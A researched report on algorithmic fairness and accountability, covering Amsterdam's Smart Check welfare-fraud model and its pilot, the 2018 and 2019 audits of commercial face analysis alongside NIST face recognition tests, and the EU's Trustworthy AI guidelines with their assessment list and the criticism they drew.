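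The city's measure also has a weakness, because it divides the number of wrong flags by everyone in the group, including the people the model was right to flag. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of all applicants in each of two groups, which the city would have called fair. If half of the applications in one group have real problems, the wrong flags all fall on the other half, so a blameless applicant in that group has a 20% chance of being investigated. If only 30% of the other group's applications have problems, a blameless applicant's chance there is about 14%, and ProPublica would have called that difference unfair.

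### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before replacing staff with software. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

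The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more and others less. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the model could use characteristics associated with it, and the reweighting made those characteristics a weaker sign that a case deserved investigation.

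This worked on the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. But Lighthouse found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, as had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The developers had also not tried to correct the difference between men and women.

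When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several of the gaps together. Lighthouse therefore overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole. The mathematics did not require what happened to parents, which was a side effect of this particular correction.

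### Advice from experts and objections from recipients

The city consulted widely, and its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Those who objected doubted that a better model would solve the problem.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. According to the City of Amsterdam's summary, the council thought treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregular applications. In its letter, the council put fraudulent applications at around 3%. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet,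 a longtime member, told the journalists. The developers addressed the complaint about particular variables by removing age and some others, but continued the project without answering the council's request to stop.

Better safeguards might not have persuaded the council. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. In the study, offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

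Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, objected that reweighting by nationality might even out the totals for migrants but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in narrower groups because there are fewer people to count. He also opposed the whole idea of using data on people's past to judge what they would do next.

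The city was more confident in public. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. Both claims were based on tests done before the pilot. The entry, last edited in September 2025, now lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes both claims.

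### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. An employee first checked whether each flagged application deserved one. Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the model's choices with what caseworkers would have done with the same files.

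According to Lighthouse's analysis, the bias had returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The corrected model was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers. It also sent more people for investigation, although it was meant to send fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to turn up a real problem.

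The City of Amsterdam gives a different account. It reported in its summary that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts of the model's performance are less certain than they sound, because any comparison with the old method has to use applications from another period. Lighthouse's account is better supported, since outsiders designed the tests and published the code and the aggregate data.

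Even so, the journalists depended on the city for the numbers. Lighthouse explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the city handed over the model and its documentation, but European data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists got back only totals. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the differences were too large to be rounding errors. ProPublica, by contrast, had individual outcomes for thousands of defendants but no access to the software.

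In the pilot, the developers saw for the first time how the corrected model handled new applications. The city had found the bias in one set of past applications and adjusted the model until its results on that set were balanced, which did not guarantee the same balance among people who applied a year later. The pilot also exposed a problem with the training data. More than half of the files the model learned from contained a problem, and a model trained on such files will tend to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

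### How much 1,600 applications can show

Some of that reversal may have been due to chance. Lighthouse gives the 22% figure for women without a margin of error, which could be large. As a rough calculation, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, a difference of 18 people. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the counts would be 160 men and about 195 women, and chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. Lighthouse also compared eight different groupings, which made it more likely that at least one would look bad by chance.

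The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that the correction had not reliably carried over to new applicants, but only weak evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women. The finding that the model flagged too many people is stronger because it uses all the applications together.

Under the first set of assumptions, even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 10% of men and 10% of women, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points either way. The city could not have ruled out a true difference of 10% against 13%. It had set the condition that it could exclude unwanted discrimination with certainty, which no model, however fair, could have met in a pilot of this size.

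### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve it. In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended that the city end the project, arguing that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. Groot Wassink later said it would have been hard to defend a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias", although his own officials had called the analysis inconclusive. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says more carefully that the city did not manage to build an algorithm that was "fair beyond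 doubt".

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. One difficulty was that nobody could say how large a gap on the city's chosen measure would legally count as discrimination. Dutch public bodies have since gathered their guidance into a single framework and begun work on an agreed method for testing profiling algorithms. But according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, lawyers and data scientists often still cannot tell how far the statistical measures overlap with the legal test.

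Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice, since the city's own test had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet did not dispute this, and said the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

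## Commercial face analysis audited twice, 2018 and 2019

In the spring of 2017, anyone could send a photograph to Microsoft, IBM or the Chinese company Megvii and get back a guess at the person's sex. The companies sold this service to software developers to build into their products. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested all three services on the same 1,270 faces. The services almost never misjudged light-skinned men, but two of the three were wrong about more than a third of dark-skinned women. A second test in August 2018 found much smaller gaps in error rates at all three companies, but large gaps at two companies that the first study had not named.

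Face analysis means guessing someone's sex or age from a photo. Police look for suspects with face recognition, which means working out whose face it is. The two audits tested only face analysis, and this later became a point of dispute.

### How the auditors built their set of faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked two photo collections that researchers already used as tests. One, from the US standards agency NIST, was meant to be geographically diverse. About 80% of the 500 people in it had lighter skin, and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, too few for a reliable error rate.

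So they made their own set from the official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Governments also publish the portraits with names attached, under permissive licences.

Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many shades. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. Three people labelled the photos, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label one step off usually made no difference. They took each person's sex from the name, title and photo, so the audit cannot show how the services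 treat transgender people. The services themselves offered only "male" and "female".

The audit needed only black-box access. In April and May 2017 the researchers submitted every photo and compared each answer with their own label. Unlike the journalists who studied COMPAS, they could choose whom to test and did not have to wait two years to learn the right answer. Customers had little other information about accuracy, since none of the three companies' documentation reported it on a standard test, and Megvii's terms disclaimed any warranty of it.

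### How the overall figure hid the worst group

The table gives the share of each group that each service misclassified. Face++ is the name of Megvii's service.

| | Share of the faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
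| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper describes these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals add up only if they are shares of each group.)

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised a service that was right about 94% of people. The overall error is an average of the four groups, weighted by their size:

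(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) = 6.3.

Overall accuracy therefore depends on who is in the test set. In NIST's older collection, lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of the people and darker-skinned women 4.4%. At the error rates in the table, Face++ would have scored almost 97% on a set with that mix while misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women. A company that tested its product on such a set might not have noticed this failure.

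Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time would also have been misleading. Among darker-skinned people, nearly all of Face++'s errors were about women, and it did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Its 16.5% error rate for all darker-skinned people, taken alone, would have looked like a general problem with dark skin.

Photo quality could have explained the difference in error rates, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than those from Rwanda and Senegal. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but the service would be very unlikely to get all 27 right if its true error rate for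 them were also 23.8%. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Hairstyles, make-up or face shapes that were rare in the training photos could also have contributed.

Gebru, one of the auditors, worked for Microsoft, whose service had the lowest overall error, so Raji and Buolamwini were not quite right when they later described the auditors as independent of the companies they tested. Still, there is no reason to doubt the result, because the method was simple enough for others to repeat and the second audit got nearly the same 2017 figure for Microsoft.

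### The second test

The researchers sent their paper, with the companies' names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on 19 December 2017. This gave them about seven weeks before the New York Times reported the findings and named the companies. Security researchers follow a similar procedure when they find a flaw in someone's software.

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Megvii after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test with the same faces on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, because police were using its face recognition software, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the first study.

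| | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The set included about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified roughly 56 of them in 2017 and four in 2018, while Amazon's misclassified about 85, and these differences are too large to be due to chance.

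Accuracy improved for darker-skinned women without getting worse for other groups. Lighter-skinned men's error rates stayed the same or fell slightly, and each company's overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Because the companies could reduce errors overall, they did not have to choose between measures of fairness, which had been a problem with COMPAS and Amsterdam's welfare model.

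### Did naming the companies make the difference?

The second test is informative because it included Amazon and Kairos. If face analysis had been improving everywhere in 2018, their services should have improved too, yet both still performed much as the companies named in the first audit had in 2017. They had also had time to update their services, since the findings had been public for more than six months, about as long as Microsoft took to release a new version after it was first notified. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is direct evidence that the audit influenced them.

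The comparison does not prove that naming companies led them to improve. The auditors did not choose at random which companies to name. They picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large market share, and companies like that may fix faults faster anyway. There were only two unnamed companies, and no one had tested either in 2017, so Amazon's service might have misclassified 45% of darker-skinned women that year and improved considerably by August 2018.

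The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect. Raji and Buolamwini report that nobody had shared the faces with any company before the second test, although a footnote in the 2018 paper invites readers to download them. The paper also explained how to rebuild the set from public websites, and IBM built a similar one for its own tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to posed portraits of politicians. But Amazon and Kairos could have read the same paper, so knowledge of the test cannot by itself explain why they did worse than the named companies.

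On balance the naming probably did speed up the repairs, but the two tests cannot show by how much.

### What the companies replied

Microsoft told the researchers that it took fairness very seriously and had already taken steps to improve. IBM announced an updated service and, as Quartz reported, said its error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%, "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy". When Raji and Buolamwini tested IBM's service, they measured an error rate of 17% for this group.

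The gap arises mostly because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. In the 2017 test the service had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so IBM's rule removed many of the hardest cases from the group where the service had done worst. IBM's figure applies to a customer who discards low-confidence answers, and the auditors' figure to one who uses every answer. A customer would need to know both, along with the share of people who get no usable answer.

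Amazon rejected the findings. It objected to the confidence threshold behind them and argued that a test of face analysis cannot show how accurate face recognition is. The objection to the threshold has some force, as IBM's case shows. But the auditors treated every company's answers the same way, so their choice of threshold does not easily explain why Amazon's service did so much worse than Microsoft's.

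Amazon's second point is correct. Software that misclassifies a woman as a man may still match two photos of her correctly, and *Actionable Auditing* did not measure matching. Neither the paper nor Amazon's argument could therefore settle whether the product was safe for police to use, and a city buying it would have wanted separate evidence of how accurately it matched faces in each group.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that she had faced "corporate hostility" for publishing research on bias in a product already on sale.

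### The danger of a narrow fix

Raji, Buolamwini and Gebru soon worried that companies could fix only what they knew an audit would measure, which was how well they guessed the sex of people in four groups. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a different set of faces and more tasks. At both Microsoft and Amazon, the gap between groups had become tiny for sex but was about 29 percentage points for age, which the earlier audits had not covered. Clarifai, which neither audit had tested, had a 19-point gap for sex.

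These results also bear on whether publicly naming companies leads them to fix their systems. By 2020 Raji and Buolamwini had named Amazon too, and its large gap between the sexes had almost disappeared, while Clarifai still had one. The figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2018 because the faces were different, but the pattern fits equally well with the idea that companies fix what an audit publicly measures and with the worry that such fixes are narrow.

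The repairs could cause harm of their own. The companies attributed their improvements largely to more varied training photos, and gathering these could put personal photos of people the software had served badly into a company's database. IBM, for example, built a collection called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who uploaded the pictures had allowed others to reuse them, but they could hardly have agreed to help train face recognition.

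### Products withdrawn and restricted

Some later changes went well beyond fixing the systems. In an expanded version of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini recount that IBM left the face recognition market and shut down the service they had tested in June 2020, after mass protests over racial injustice in the United States. Amazon barred police from using its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had by then restricted or banned the technology.

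The audits' influence on this is much harder to judge than their influence on the 2018 repairs. Amazon shareholders and a US senator had cited *Gender Shades* in letters calling for limits or scrutiny. But the companies acted within weeks of the protests and more than two years after the study appeared.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

The two audits lacked evidence on face matching, which NIST supplied in December 2019 with results for 189 algorithms from most of the industry. The majority performed differently for different groups. When comparing two photos to decide whether they showed the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. But a few highly accurate programs for searching a database had no detectable difference in false matches.

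NIST's tests also partly address the problem of narrow fixes. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on a large collection of photos. The developers know what NIST will measure, but they never see the photos, so they cannot tune their software to them. The tests are free, but they are voluntary, and they cover the software a developer submits, which may be newer than what a police force has installed. Patrick Grother, who presented NIST's work in *Face Recognition* (2026), warned customers about relying on old algorithms.

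Face recognition is now very accurate overall. Recent algorithms found a 2004 portrait of Grother in a database with 12 million other people, using later photos taken in shadow or with the head turned far to one side. But error rates can still differ greatly between groups. Grother's slides include results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics on men aged 20 to 35. Each comparison involved two different men born in the same country, and the threshold for declaring a match was the same worldwide. The last column applies each false match rate to a hypothetical search through 10,000 such men, none of whom is the person sought.

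| Country of birth | False matches | Expected false matches in 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 0.4 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 2.7 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 6.5 |

A Ghanaian man was about 15 times as likely as a Polish man to be falsely matched to a stranger from his own country. An operator could reduce false matches for everyone by setting a stricter threshold for searches, but the system would then miss more real ones. Some search programs also work differently from a long series of single comparisons, so the last column is only a rough guide.

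One algorithm cannot show whether such differences are shrinking across the industry. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, tracks them for each algorithm and separates two causes. Bad lighting or a badly placed camera mostly makes software fail to recognise the right person. Better cameras will not remove the differences in false matches, which appear even in excellent photos, possibly because the training data had too few faces from some groups. *Saving Face* had also found large gaps in age estimation. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, those differences between groups were falling among the newest programs in NIST's May 2026 results.

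NIST measures false matches with high-quality portraits, whereas a shop or a detective may have only a blurred frame from a security camera. Grother showed that very low resolution alone can cause false matches. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers after false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months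 pregnant and security footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

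## The European guidelines that defined trustworthy AI

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Companies and governments in many countries were also writing AI principles at the time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, most of them released after 2016, and found that 73 mentioned transparency but only 28 mentioned trust. The European group made trustworthiness the overall aim and listed what a system needs to achieve it. In 2020 it turned the list into a questionnaire for companies. Much of the list has since entered EU law, although the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the end of 2027 at the earliest.

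### The terms it joined

*Artificial intelligence by any other name* (Stix, 2022) compares several names for desirable AI that were already in use. "Ethical AI" usually meant systems that fit human moral values, though it could also suggest a machine that makes moral judgements. "AI for good", a phrase the UN's telecommunications agency promoted, meant using AI to pursue the UN's development goals. "Beneficial AI" came from researchers, who met at a conference in Asilomar, California, and drew up principles that 5,720 people signed. "Responsible AI" referred more to the conduct of the people who build and run a system. Stix notes that all four terms are open to interpretation, which may have suited some of the people who used them.

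"Trustworthy AI" came into use alongside these terms. Several EU countries put it in their national strategies, and the OECD and the G20 adopted it in 2019, though the G20 did not define it. Stix also compared American policy documents from before and after the European group's first draft, and found no version of the phrase in the earlier ones. A later presidential order used "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title without defining it. The timing suggests European influence, but Stix concedes that American officials may have chosen the phrase independently. Stix had coordinated the European group's work, and so was not a neutral judge of its influence.

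### How the group reached its definition

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from various sectors and fields. The group did most of its work internally, but it published a draft in December 2018 and invited comments. It received more than 500, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

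The draft had two conditions. AI should have an "ethical purpose", which included respect for fundamental rights and the law, and it should be technically robust, because even well-meant systems do harm if they work badly. In the final text, the group made obeying the law a separate condition and widened the meaning of robustness. Trustworthy AI should be:

- lawful, meaning that it complies with every law that applies to it
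- ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values
- robust, meaning that it works reliably, withstands attack and does no unintended harm to the society around it

A program that works out from shopping records which customers are pregnant may be unethical even if it is accurate and, in some countries, lawful. The final text also gave more guidance on what to do when ethical requirements conflict, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

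The group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means being open about what a system does and able to explain its decisions. From these it derived seven practical requirements covering human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Robustness appears twice in the scheme, as one of the three conditions and as one of the seven requirements. Stix still considers the requirements clear and verifiable, and knew of no other government that had spelled out its preferred term in this way.

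### The self-assessment list, tried on an invented hiring tool

The group drafted a list of questions to help companies check their systems against the seven requirements. It tested the list in the second half of 2019, interviewed 50 companies, and published the final version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. A company answers the questions itself, ideally with a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. ALTAI was voluntary, and companies had no official way to show that they had followed it, as Inside Global Tech pointed out in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

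Suppose a company sells software that scores applications for call-centre jobs. Recruiters see the applicants ranked by score and interview those near the top. The table lists one shortened question from each requirement.

| Requirement | Question | What the company can show from a desk | What only use can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Are there procedures to stop users relying on the system too much? | Training slides that tell recruiters to use their own judgement | Whether recruiters notice when a score is wrong |
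| Technical robustness and safety | Are there steps to monitor and document accuracy? | A monitoring plan | How well the people hired do the job |
| Privacy and data governance | Can people withdraw consent and have their data deleted? | A policy and a delete button | What happened to real deletion requests |
| Transparency | Did you explain the system's decisions to users? | A screen that lists the reasons for each score | Whether recruiters understand the reasons |
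| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Do you have a way to measure fairness as you have defined it? | A chosen definition and a formula | The share of real applicants selected from each group |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Did you inform and consult affected workers in advance? | Minutes of a meeting | Whether recruiters lose the skill of judging applications |
| Accountability | Can outsiders report risks or bias? | An email address | What people reported and what the company changed |

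The company could truthfully answer yes to all seven questions before any recruiter had used the software. The same is true of most of ALTAI's questions, and some require even less. For example, a company can answer yes when asked whether it has considered setting up an ethics review board, even if it considered the idea only briefly and rejected it.

A company that measures fairness can answer yes to the fairness question, even if its software puts 30% of men and 18% of women on the interview list. ALTAI has no threshold above which a gap counts as unfair. However, the group recommends assessing the system's effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and suggests asking directly in that assessment whether the system may discriminate.

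Some questions can be answered by testing the system before it is put into use. The company can pay someone to try to break into it, or run it on last year's applications and compare the scores of men and women. Amsterdam's developers did much the same with old welfare applications, but the balance they achieved in those tests did not last in the live pilot.

Over-reliance is hard to judge until recruiters work with the software. If they interviewed exactly the top-ranked applicants for 98 of 100 vacancies, the ranking might be excellent, or the recruiters might have stopped reading the applications. The company could find out by giving a few strong applications falsely low scores, counting how many of those applicants the recruiters still choose to interview, and then making sure the others get an interview too. Accuracy is even harder to judge because the company, like St George's, never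 sees how the people it rejected would have done.

The High-Level Expert Group wanted its assessment list, ALTAI, to make people think about risks they might have overlooked. A developer who had never considered whether recruiters would stop reading applications might well do so after reading the list. The group did not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI would meet the seven requirements. Its glossary defines an audit as an independent examination, so a self-assessment does not qualify as one. An outsider can learn very little from a completed list about how the system behaves.

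### A staged internal audit

In the same year, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, proposed a more demanding procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They borrowed from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers have to document how a product might fail before anyone uses it. Staff outside the product team carry out the audit in five stages, each producing documents that the next one needs.

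The hiring tool's auditors would begin with scoping, in which they state what the software is for, check that purpose against the company's ethical principles, and work out whom it might harm. In the next stage, mapping, they would find out who built and approved each part, interview those people, and start a list of possible failures. For example, the software might mark down career gaps and so reject mothers returning to work. In the third stage, they would collect the documents that should exist and report any that are missing as findings. These documents include a record of where the training data came from and a summary of how well the model performs for different groups.

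The auditors test the software only at this point. They might submit pairs of applications that differ only in a two-year gap, and rate each failure by how likely and how serious it is. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles they started from, and the company decides whether to fix the product, launch it or abandon it.

This company might answer "yes" to ALTAI's question about bias testing. The staged audit would give it a list of specific failures, the test results for each, and a record of who decided to accept the remaining risk. But like ALTAI, the audit takes place mostly before launch, so it cannot show what recruiters will do with the scores, and the company can keep the results to itself. Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and meant their procedure to complement external audits.

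### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

One of the sharpest critics of the guidelines had helped to write them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who represented Europe's universities in the group, called them a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. In an opinion article that appeared as the guidelines came out, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument behind this objection:

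1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards whoever trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is right, calling a system untrustworthy is equally mistaken, like giving a number a colour.

Some philosophers reject the first step, arguing that to trust something is to make a rational judgement about what it will do, and that it doesn't need motives to be trusted. On one version of this view, a doctor trusts a diagnostic program once she relies on it without continuing to check its performance. This view explains how people can trust machines, but it leaves little difference between a trustworthy program and a reliable one, so critics can reply that "reliable AI" would be the better name.

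Zanotti and colleagues accept that trusting a machine differs from trusting a person, and propose keeping a separate notion of trust for each. They argue that in both cases someone is vulnerable, depends on the person or machine to do a task, and wants some assurance beyond a good record. A person's moral obligations may provide that assurance, while for software it comes from properties such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They give the example of programs that detect skin cancer very accurately in tests but do worse on dark skin.

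That example is weaker than it looks, because a program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for those patients. Their point about responsibility is stronger. If a program makes a wrong diagnosis and nobody can reconstruct how, its high accuracy does not settle who should be held responsible. The word "reliable" does not cover this problem, so the guidelines are entitled to define "trustworthy" to cover it. Metzinger's objection is then a warning that readers will take "trustworthy" in its everyday sense.

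Stix develops this warning, and counts at least five meanings that "trustworthy AI" runs together:

- people trust the technology to work properly and safely
- the technology deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it
- they see it as trustworthy
- they experience it as trustworthy
- it deserves everyone's trust

Three of these describe people's attitudes and two describe the technology. The maker of the hiring tool could add a friendly explanation screen that makes recruiters more confident, then advertise the software as more trustworthy even though its scores were no better. Stix half-seriously suggests writing "trustworthy AI™" for anything that meets the group's full definition.

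For *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) read roughly 100 guidelines and found no single principle that all of them linked to trust. Reinhardt argues that trustworthiness had become an umbrella term for almost anything good, with little thought for conflicts such as the one between transparency and privacy. ALTAI does better than most on this point because it includes a question about whether the company documents such conflicts and explains its choices, but it has no rule for making those choices.

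### The charge of public relations

Metzinger also called the guidelines "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Times Higher Education reported his broader claim that companies encourage ethical debate to delay regulation, which he called ethics washing. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final text, agreed in *The European Commission's ethics*. After the Commission published a white paper on AI in 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, asked whether the ethicists in the group had been only a fig leaf.

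The group was open about its commercial motive, writing in ALTAI that it hoped its approach would make European organisations global leaders in AI. Metzinger did not object to this in itself. In a 2021 interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right and explained how "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" might set European products apart from American and Chinese ones.

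Later events offer less support for the claim about delay. Two years after the guidelines, the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, and Stix found that its duties for high-risk systems closely matched the seven requirements. Companies may have hoped for delay in 2019, but the guidelines evidently did not prevent regulation. The worry about marketing has more support, since Stix noted in 2022 that no law governed which products a company could call trustworthy.

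### What researchers did with the term

NIST published its own list in January 2023, as part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Most of the list overlaps with the European requirements. NIST gives more prominence to whether a system works as intended, and its list has no separate entry for obeying the law, human oversight or the environment.

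In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Probasco, Toney and Curlee of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used NIST's terms to measure how much research touches on these subjects. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, such as "safety", "bias" and "trust". They left out "valid" and "accurate" because these words were too common. About 14% of the papers, or 322,209, contained at least one keyword, and the number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as a whole, especially since 2016.

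To find out what the words meant in context, they read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. Roughly half of the "safety" papers were about using AI to make something else safer, such as a building site. About a third of the "reliability" papers had a similar focus, for example on tunnel-boring machines. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination, as in the "weights and biases" of a model.

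The 14% therefore overestimates research on trustworthy AI, but by an unknown amount, because the most cited papers may not resemble the rest. The growth is also weak evidence that the guidelines had any influence, since it began before they existed and the words are much older. Calls for papers from 11 major AI conferences better show what the field had begun to ask for. Between 2019 and 2023, mentions of fairness and accountability each rose from none to six.

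Researchers and governments still had different priorities, though their definitions differed less. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared the same papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States. Accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the rarest in the research.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* covers a much smaller group, researchers who publish at two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The review started with 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 after excluding short abstracts, literature reviews and papers that only mentioned the need for trustworthy AI. Of these, 21 mentioned transparency as part of trustworthiness, while only three mentioned reliability and three mentioned safety. Reliability and robustness were the most common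 terms in the much larger and more technical collection that Probasco and colleagues searched.

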